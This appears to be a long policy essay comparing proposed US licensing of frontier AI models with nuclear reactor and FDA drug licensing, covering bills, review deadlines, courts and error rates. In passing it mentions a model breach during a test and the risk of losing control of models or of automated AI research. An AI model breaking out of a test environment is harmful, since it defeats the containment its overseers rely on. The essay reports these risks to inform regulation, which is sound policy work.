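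Definitions of harm can also leave out the same incident. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which would cover a test. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed did damage on that scale. Because the definition is based on risk, officials could still argue, without waiting for a catastrophe, that a break-in during a test reveals a risk of something much worse, but they would have to persuade whoever reviewed their decision.

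Triggers based on incidents also have the weakness that defining an incident can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the phrase "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's proposed framework with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the United States still had no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

### Training, internal use and release

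A law can require permission at three points: before a developer trains a model, before its staff or its own agents use the model, and before the public gets it. An earlier requirement prevents more kinds of harm but forces officials to decide with less evidence.

A release is easy to define and hard to hide, and by then officials can test the finished model and attach conditions that suit its actual abilities. But a strict release licence could increase the risk from developers' internal use of their models, which it does not cover. While Larkspur waited for approval, it could keep using its model inside the company, perhaps with less protection than it would have built for customers. A long queue would prolong this unlicensed use of the strongest models.

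A licence for internal use would close that gap, and the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment move towards one. But officials cannot tell whether a model is safe to use without testing it, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test. Requiring approval before internal use would not have prevented the breach if the law treated testing as a step towards approval. The law would need separate rules for tests, such as isolation from the internet and somebody on duty with the power to stop them. Evaluators already working inside the company could check those arrangements, but an office that received a finished application months later could not.

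Staff may also try a new version of a model internally every week, and a 30-day review of each would halt ordinary work, including work on safety. A regulator could instead approve a set of conditions for internal use once and then inspect the company's compliance. This would be somewhat less precise, since nobody would examine each version, but it would take far less work.

Requiring permission to train is the earliest intervention. It could prevent a dangerous model from existing, so nobody could steal it or lose control of it during a test. But officials would have to judge a forecast of the model, so their errors would probably be larger. In the mathematical model described earlier, doubling the typical error raises a lone regulator's chance of misjudging a project from 0.16 to 0.31, whether the project is good or harmful. A mistaken refusal would also be almost impossible to discover,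 because there would be no AI model to test later.

The Sanders–Casar bill has those drawbacks. Developers would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and further approval before deployment. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* adds that companies would have to suspend advanced work until regulators had established safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines to include systems able to plan and carry out actions that could destroy humanity. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad range of abilities became unacceptable. If developers needed a permit to train a model, regulators would have to make that decision before anyone had measured the model's abilities.

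Some proposals regulate the pace of development between these points. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into them, and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision takes a milder approach to the same danger by adding disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

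Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main elements as risk assessments before training and internal use, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access". The outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.

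An unusual advantage of the waiting period is that it doesn't depend on officials judging the model correctly. Developers and outside evaluators would get two or three months to notice something wrong. But a fixed wait delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and it achieves little if nobody uses the time to investigate. Casar objected that slowing development would not be enough, and said Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a pause or ban is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

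### Too much power for the Commerce Department

The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE bills would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. The department already has CAISSI, the testing centre formerly called CAISI, so it would not have to start from nothing. The department also answers to a member of the president's cabinet.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House was drawing CAISSI closer and that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). ABC News' copy of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the centre "tiny" and says that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Informal reporting would be a problem for a licensing office even if nobody gave an improper order, because testers who know that the White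 House hears their findings first may soften them. Outsiders cannot check findings that the centre no longer publishes.

The department's handling of chip exports added to the distrust. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce agents investigated it for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had influenced his decisions. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. The inquiry may find nothing wrong, but under the SAFE AI Act the same secretary would decide whether to block a model, and the companies affected would include some of Nvidia's largest customers.

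Moving the power to another body does not necessarily make it more independent of the president. The head of the Sanders–Casar department would also sit in the cabinet. Warner's board would divide the authority among several members, which would increase independence only if the president could not easily replace them. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, still only a framework when Broadband Breakfast described it on 28 November, would require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Presidential control would matter less for those companies, but an unpopular developer might lose its charter because of an election, regardless of its safety record.

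Supporters of a Commerce regulator can reply that the president already has much of this power and uses it without published criteria. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise both due process and strong oversight. If the statute required the department to give written reasons and keep a record of the test results, the department would have less discretion than it had in the June hold, even under the same secretary.

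### A judge instead of an official

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could halt a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, who would make the final decision. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. Lutnick could not have taken Fable 5 offline with a letter. He would have had to show a court that the flaw created a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a judge with no stake in the dispute would have heard the arguments over how severe Amazon's findings were.

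Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is. He suspects that Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its safety concerns. His criticism that the draft raises the legal bar seems right, since it would replace a broad but doubtful export power with a narrow one. However, the draft would give the government better information by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours, and developers to test their models and report major incidents.

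Requiring both an official and a judge to object tends to let more harmful releases through and block fewer good ones. Suppose the judge forms an independent opinion that is as accurate as the regulator's, and both apply the ordinary standard. In the example with five developers, the probability that the harmful release goes ahead then rises from 0.09 to 0.17, and the probability of wrongly blocking the good one falls from 0.16 to 0.03. A judge who deferred to the department would change neither figure. A judge who understood the tests poorly would add random errors, and the developer would be paying skilled lawyers to make the most of any doubt.

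The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would bring in the court later, after the government had blocked a model. Even if the ruling were the same, the developer, rather than the government, would bear the delay. The model would normally stay off the market during the case unless the court suspended the order, whereas it would normally stay available if the government had to win first. Later review seems better for grave and urgent dangers, provided the court hears the case quickly, because a developer can wait a month more easily than a hospital can undo an attack. The argument for requiring the government to win first is stronger when the risk is moderate.

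Neither procedure would correct a false approval. A legislature that wanted balance could also let outside evaluators ask a court to review an approval, though this would lead to more litigation and delay.

### What states may add

In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a draft bill that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". In July, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, narrowed the override to transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office said the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills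 Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By November Trahan had changed her position, and her revised version would override only weaker state laws. The SAFE and MONITOR bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's would still override at least some state laws.

Lieu has argued for federal action by pointing to developers' wish to avoid 50 different sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast reported that he asked industry in November to choose between federal rules and rules from every state. But he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

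The dispute over a release licence is partly about how many authorities should be able to block a model. A state cannot allow the release of a model that the federal regulator has refused. It can only add conditions or, in principle, require its own licence, which would act as a second veto for people in that state. A second veto is most useful if the federal regulator becomes too friendly to industry, because a state official might still object, but it makes matters worse if the federal regulator is already too cautious. Congress cannot know in advance which kind of regulator it will get, so a compromise might let states add reporting and disclosure duties while leaving the release decision to one authority.

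### Votes, a veto and the calendar

MeriTalk reported in October that President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and favours voluntary commitments. He therefore seems likely to veto any strong bill. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators might have to join a united Democratic Party. Even ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, which would require four Republicans.

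Sponsors could tell the president that the MONITOR Act would only write his own practice into law. That was true of the approvals, but the administration had kept its criteria secret and could change them at will, which a statute might prevent. Sponsors could also attach a measure to a bill that he wanted to sign. Legislators were already trying to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

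Bills that have not passed lapse when the Congress ends at the start of January 2027. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before then, but on 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Gottheimer's bill was before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing on the original FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a package of other AI bills that the House Science Committee had approved. Trahan might go ahead with her revision without him.

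The Senate negotiations will also change when Democrats take control, because Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, its federal safety standards might not bind developers until September 2028.

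## US nuclear reactor licensing after 1979

Opponents of licensing can also use Senator Lindsey Graham's comparison of AI models with nuclear power plants. American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and none from 1979 to 2003. People often blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the one federal agency that must approve every commercial reactor. If they are right, a single regulator can stop a technology.

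Orders for new reactors had almost ceased before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the stricter rules that the NRC introduced afterwards are unlikely to explain the decline. Those rules probably did make reactors slower and more expensive to build, in ways that an AI licence could repeat.

### A permit to build and a licence to operate

In the 1970s, a company needed two permissions to build and operate a reactor (Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*). It first applied for a construction permit by submitting a preliminary design and a proposed site. If the NRC, which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, approved both, the company could start building. As construction neared its end, the company applied for an operating licence. Each step was a legal process in which opponents could object (Lochbaum,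 2014, *Nuclear Licensing*).

This arrangement helped the regulator, which could learn more from a nearly finished plant than from a preliminary design. It could also use what it had learned from other plants during the years of construction. But the company had spent most of its money before it knew whether the plant could open, or in what form. A new requirement during construction might also force it to tear out finished work.

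In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which grants a construction permit and a conditional operating licence together. A company can settle most licensing questions before it starts building, but it has to complete more of the design first.

### The pause and the new requirements

On 28 March 1979, equipment failure and operator error caused the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, to lose coolant, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) puts the average dose nearby at 1.7 millirem, less than two days of normal background radiation.

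The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paused licensing. It issued four full-power operating licences in 1978, none in 1979 and two in 1980. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, the NRC also introduced hundreds of new requirements, on matters such as containment, fire protection and backup cooling, which applied to plants already running or half built. The institute supports nuclear power, and in the article Ted Nordhaus blames regulation for much of the rise in costs.

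*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which Nordhaus co-wrote and quotes, covers the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and later entered service, the median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and the median construction time was 2.2 times as long. The costs are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built overnight.

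Reactor construction had already been slowing for a decade before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a Congressional Budget Office report dated February 1979, found that the time needed to plan, license and build a plant had grown from six or seven years to ten or eleven. For construction alone, the Energy Information Administration gives an average of 7 years for plants with permits from 1965 to 1970 and 11 years for those with permits from 1973 to 1977. Companies finished many of the later plants after the accident, so the 11-year average includes delays from both before and after it.

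### Orders before and after the accident

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists what utilities and the regulator did each year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
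| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 41 |

Annual reactor orders fell by 95% between 1973 and 1978. In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Of the 124 cancellations in the whole period, 53 came before 1979.

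The NRC issued 46 construction permits in those four years, mostly for reactors that utilities had ordered during the boom. It was approving new plants much faster than utilities were ordering them. After the accident it licensed another 51 reactors to run at full power, and the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. Poberejsky and Gex write that officials issued no licences for new plants for 30 years. That is true only of plants that nobody had started by 1979.

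After issuing two construction permits in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorised no new reactor construction for about 33 years, until it approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012. For most of that time, it had no applications to decide. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, the NRC received its first five applications for combined licences in 2007 and another 12 in 2008. The NRC's reviews did contribute to the last part of the gap, since by the end of 2011 it had granted none of these licences and the earliest applicants had been waiting about four years.

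A regulator may be partly responsible for a lack of applications, because a company that expects a long and unpredictable review may not apply. Lists of refusals omit such companies, so a better test of the regulator's responsibility is whether regulation made reactors too expensive to order.

### Regulation and the cost of building

Nordhaus links two jumps in American reactor construction costs, in the early 1970s and early 1980s, to changes in the rules. The first jump followed a 1971 ruling in the Calvert Cliffs case, in which a federal appeals court held that reactor licensing had to comply fully with a new environmental law. Plants finished under the revised rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. Nordhaus says licensing stopped for two years, but official figures show eight construction permits and six full-power licences in 1972, which suggests that it slowed rather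 than stopped.

Utilities also placed more orders in 1972 and 1973 than in any other years. If the ruling discouraged them from ordering reactors, the effect took three years to appear. They may have needed that long to see what the new rules would cost.

Costs rose steeply even among plants finished before the rules of the 1980s. In *Three Mile Island (1979) doesn’t lead to decline of U.S. nuclear power*, a member of a history forum quotes a paper by Lovering and colleagues on 48 reactors that companies started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Their overnight cost rose by 187%.

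*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to find the causes. It divides the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. Companies were mainly paying more people to plan, check and redo the work, and materials mattered much less. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 estimate from Oak Ridge, a federal laboratory, that plants needed only 25% to 50% more material than in the early 1970s.

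Regulation could explain much of that. The government database used in the study lists the causes as a growing number of safety rules, design changes made to meet them, rework, inflexible quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and poor morale resulting from all of these.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. They estimate that direct interference from safety oversight, such as inspections that held up work, caused about 30% of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. This probably understates regulation's effect, because safety rules also prompted some redesigns and may have contributed to the low morale. But the estimate covers only one building, whose direct costs were just 3% or 4% of the whole plant's.

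The speed of construction is better evidence of the accident's effect. The amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, as the new requirements arrived. Over the whole period, this rate fell five or six times as fast as in American construction generally.

Roger Pielke considers the NRC's power to demand changes during construction the costliest regulatory tool of the years after the 1979 accident. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, he writes that officials used this power broadly on unfinished plants. His explanation fits the timing of the cost increase and the large share of it that went to engineers and supervisors, but it cannot account for the decade of rising costs before 1979 unless earlier rules or some other cause also contributed.

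### Demand, interest rates and management

Utilities ordered so many reactors in the early 1970s because they expected electricity use to keep doubling about every ten years, as it had for decades. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed sharply. Utilities that had planned for demand to double no longer needed the plants they had on order, and cancelling a plant was cheapest before construction began.

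Reactors were also performing badly. In 1974 the average American reactor produced 48% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, compared with 88% in 2003. A buyer in 1975 would therefore have expected to get about half of a plant's potential output for the full price. The Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions* adds that rising electricity prices in the mid-1970s led to closer scrutiny of utilities' construction spending, which made large and uncertain projects harder to defend.

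High interest rates hurt nuclear power especially because a company has to borrow for years before it can sell any electricity. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion before interest and the company spends the money evenly until it opens. At 5% interest over six years, borrowing adds about $160 million. It adds $350 million if the rate doubles to 10%, $360 million if construction takes twelve years at 5%, and $870 million if both happen. Slow licensing and high rates together therefore raise the interest bill by about $710 million, compared with $390 million for the sum of their separate effects.

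Some companies managed their projects very poorly. A public utility group in Washington State tried to build five plants on three sites with three reactor designs, and the effort ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews in which skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews' schedules clashed. Inspectors may have caused some of the schedule clashes, but they were not responsible for the missing tools.

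Better management could avoid much of the delay and added cost. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that a Florida utility finished its St. Lucie 2 reactor in six years, for about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The utility was building the reactor when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and it had the same regulator as other US utilities. Pielke reports costs of nearly $11,000 per kilowatt for some plants finished after the accident.

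In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nuclear plants carried too many financial risks, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992). The office listed uncertain demand, very high capital costs and operating problems, as well as increasing regulation.

### Costs in other countries

If the NRC caused the rise in costs, reactors in countries with other regulators should have stayed cheaper. Lovering and colleagues found that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

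Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) dispute this in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They object that overnight costs leave out interest, which hides much of the added cost of long delays. They also argue that the original paper's €73 billion total for France's reactors is too low, and that including the costs and interest that French auditors excluded would raise it to €106 billion. Only South Korea's costs fell in the modern era, and those figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit.

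Both sides are partly right. The American increase was unusually large, so something specific to the United States made matters worse, and the NRC is an obvious candidate. But costs also rose in Canada, West Germany and India, where the NRC had no authority. Even France, where one state-owned utility built standard designs in series, paid more for each new class of reactor. (Foreign regulators tightened their own rules too, so this comparison tests the effect of the American regulator better than it tests the effect of regulation in general.)

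Repeating a design didn't stop costs from rising in America. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked at the four standard designs that companies had built most often. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

The Vogtle project shows that reactors could still be expensive after the old licensing system was replaced. The plant had a combined licence and used a design that the NRC had already certified. According to the Energy Information Administration, it was expected to cost $14 billion when it was approved. By 2020 estimates had reached $25 billion. Workers at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The NRC also licensed reactors at several other sites, including Fermi in Michigan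 and Turkey Point in Florida, but the owners did not build them.

### How much the regulator can explain

Poberejsky and Gex make the strongest claim for the effect of the Three Mile Island accident, estimating that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident and the response to it. They compare the United States with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries that resembles it before 1979, and attribute the later difference to the accident. Their estimate therefore also includes the effect of anything else that held back American utilities after 1979, such as their earlier overestimates of demand.

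The estimate of 200 extra reactors looks too high given how few utilities were ordering. If they had kept ordering at the 1975 to 1978 rate, they would have ordered about 133 reactors between 1980 and 2020, and they had been cancelling more reactors than they ordered. Reaching 200 would have required a strong recovery in orders, which is possible but needs its own explanation.

The new rules of 1979 cannot explain the fall in orders before that year. They can explain at most 57% of the cancellations, since the other 43% came earlier. The true share is probably well below that, because utilities were already cancelling about nine reactors a year from 1975 to 1978, compared with about ten a year from 1979 to 1984. But the later cancellations did more damage. Poberejsky and Gex count 32 reactors abandoned during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. The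 combination of new rules and high interest rates could have discouraged companies enough to abandon half-built plants.

For construction costs, 30% is a reasonable lower estimate of regulation's share, although it rests on a study of only one building. The share could exceed half if safety rules also caused most of the redesign and lost productivity. Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident raised costs through new requirements and longer construction.

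Weak demand and poor finances best explain the collapse of 1974 to 1978, when nearly all of the fall in orders occurred. Earlier regulation may have contributed by raising costs. Bad management explains why some plants cost several times as much as others under the same rules, but it explains less well why every utility stopped ordering. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the stall, because each made the others worse, as delay and interest rates did in the example of the $1 billion plant.

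The NRC probably made it harder for an already weak industry to recover, and some of the reactors that companies gave up in the early 1980s might have run safely for decades.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Reviews had become expensive by the time NuScale applied for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016. The company said it had spent over $500 million preparing the application. The NRC certified the design six years later, in January 2023. In November 2023, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first plant because its expected price had risen and too few towns had agreed to buy the electricity.

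In 2024, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to speed up such reviews and reduced some of the fees it charges applicants. The act also changed the agency's mission statement to require that it avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The earlier statement gave no grounds for faulting the agency when a plant went unbuilt.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, went further. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* says that it gave the NRC nine months to propose revised rules and 18 months to finish them. The order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. If the NRC misses a deadline, the hourly fees it can collect are capped, but the applicant still cannot build without approval. This is much safer than approving an application automatically when time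 runs out.

During 2026 the NRC changed most stages of its licensing process. In March it finished new licensing rules for designs unlike the reactors now in service. A developer can now show that its design meets a safety standard, whereas older rules often required particular equipment (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026).

A rule on environmental reviews took effect on 26 May. NRC staff reached general findings on 100 of the 119 issues they examined, according to the National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). An applicant whose plant fits the assumptions behind a finding can cite it and skip the full analysis, which saves officials a great deal of repeated work.

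In October the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to let applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military had already tested. It says it will still judge each design independently. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that some of this data would be classified and that civilian oversight would weaken. Reviewers who rely on the sponsoring department's data may also repeat its mistakes.

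A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule published on 3 November limits hearings in which members of the public contest an application to 18 months for a complex case, 12 for a simpler one and six for the simplest (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). Hearings used to start only after NRC staff had finished their technical review. They will now start once the agency accepts an objection as worth hearing, so the hearing and the review can run at the same time. The NRC says the safety standards have not changed.

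The agency may not be able to apply those standards as carefully as before. It has lost staff unusually quickly, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. At a Senate hearing in May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Shorter reviews by less experienced people will probably produce more mistaken approvals and refusals.

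### Consequences for an AI licence

A review as long as NuScale's would be far too slow for AI. A reactor design can sell for decades, so a company has a long time to recover the cost of a six-year review. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, which is shorter than even the NRC's new 18-month limit. However, one approval of an AI model covers every copy, while a reactor builder needs permission for each site. An AI authority could therefore review each model thoroughly, provided it did so quickly. It could save time by reusing findings from a developer's previous model, as long as testers looked carefully for what had changed.

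Proposals that would require one permit to train a model and another to release it closely resemble the two-step reactor licence. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer from earlier, gets permission to train a model and spends $1 billion on it. The authority then learns of a new danger and adds a test. If Larkspur can pass by improving its filters, the delay may be only a few weeks, as it was for Anthropic in June 2026. If the test concerns the training data, Larkspur may have to start training again.

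An authority could promise to judge each model by the rules in force when training began. That would protect developers from the rework that drove reactors far over budget, but it would also oblige officials to ignore a danger they had just discovered. A better rule might let officials add requirements late only for severe risks, with written reasons, and have them prefer changes that a developer can make to a finished model. The combined reactor licence is less helpful as a precedent than it seems, because engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour from its design far better than developers can predict a model's abilities before training.

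The NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates and bills applicants by the hour. Pielke contrasts this with natural gas projects, whose developers pay thousands of dollars in filing fees, while a reactor applicant may pay tens of millions. Applicants pay for every extra question the agency asks, and the agency has little financial reason to ask fewer. A similar bill would be a minor expense for a frontier AI developer, but it could stop a university or a small company from applying.

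A great advantage of fees is that they pay for testers when Congress provides no new money, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025. A fixed fee scaled to the developer's revenue could fund the work without rewarding slow reviews or shutting out small applicants.

The hardest problem to correct is which harms the regulator is held responsible for. For most of its history, the NRC had to answer for accidents but not for the coal that utilities burned instead of building reactors. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that more nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution. They assume a grid that is 94% nuclear, which is hard to believe, but even 1% of their estimate would be 23,000 deaths. By comparison, long-term studies of people living around Three Mile Island have found no detectable effect on their health.

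The accidents that strict rules prevented are also invisible, so this comparison doesn't prove that the rules were too strict. It does suggest that a regulator should have to estimate both losses. With each refusal or long delay, an AI authority could publish its estimate of what the public would lose by waiting, for example because hospitals would find software flaws later. The estimates would often be wrong, but publishing them would let other people challenge them.

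## Drug approval: measuring both kinds of error

The harm of a refusal is hard to see, but economists and doctors have spent decades estimating it for medicines. The FDA keeps dated records of its decisions, so researchers can compare patient outcomes for drugs it approved quickly and drugs it approved slowly.

### From first trial to pharmacy

A company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials, which may involve thousands of people, randomly assign each patient to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The company must name in advance the trial's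 endpoint, which is the outcome it will use to judge the drug, such as survival after a year.

The company then applies for approval. A 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, set review deadlines of six months for drugs that seemed to offer something new and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. If the FDA misses the deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. A trial, by contrast, can go ahead unless the FDA objects. This difference makes sense because an early trial exposes a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, while a product may reach millions of people.

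FDA staff check the company's data and sometimes consult a committee of outside experts. They then approve the drug or tell the company in writing what is wrong. After approval, doctors and patients report adverse reactions, and the agency can add a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, to the label or press the company to withdraw the drug. The People's Pharmacy's *Do Quick Approvals Mean More Safety Concerns?* describes an analysis of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, a third of which later raised serious safety concerns. Many of these approvals were probably correct, since a drug with a newly discovered risk can still do far more good than harm.

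### The best error rate for each disease

A useless drug can look good in a trial if the patients who took it happened to recover. Companies and regulators usually set the standard of evidence so that a useless drug would pass 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that percentage should be if the aim is to minimize overall harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) describe the method in detail in an earlier version of the paper.

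In their model, a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and the two are equally likely before the trial. On a scale where death counts as 1, the harm to each patient from approving a useless drug is 0.07, an estimate of the average harm from medical treatment. The harm from refusing a drug that works is the severity of the disease, allowing for existing treatments, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer but only 0.05 for prostate cancer.

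After the trial, the FDA should approve the drug if refusing it has a larger expected loss than approving it. For pancreatic cancer, refusing a working drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the agency should approve any drug with more than a 9% chance of working (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71)). A prostate cancer drug would need a chance of about 58%.

The calculation also sets the size of the trial. A larger trial reduces both errors, but it gives more people a drug that may not work and makes everyone else wait longer for it if it does.

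| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined and too lax for the other five. The published version of their paper gives ranges instead, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The FDA has often been stricter than 2.5%, because it has traditionally wanted two successful trials for most drugs. A useless drug would pass both only 0.06% of the time.

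The results depend heavily on the assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not. If only one drug in four works and the trials stay the same size, the same formula lowers the best figure from 28% to about 16% for pancreatic cancer and from 3.3% to about 1.7% for heart disease. The usual standard is then too lax for heart disease instead of too strict. The model also assumes that every useless drug does the same amount of harm. Its safest conclusion is that a single standard for every product will be wrong for most of them.

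### Approvals just before a deadline

A review deadline may push officials to approve products that they would otherwise have questioned for longer. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared new drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% later got a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

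The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their deadlines. If so, the comparison group would have been small and unusual.

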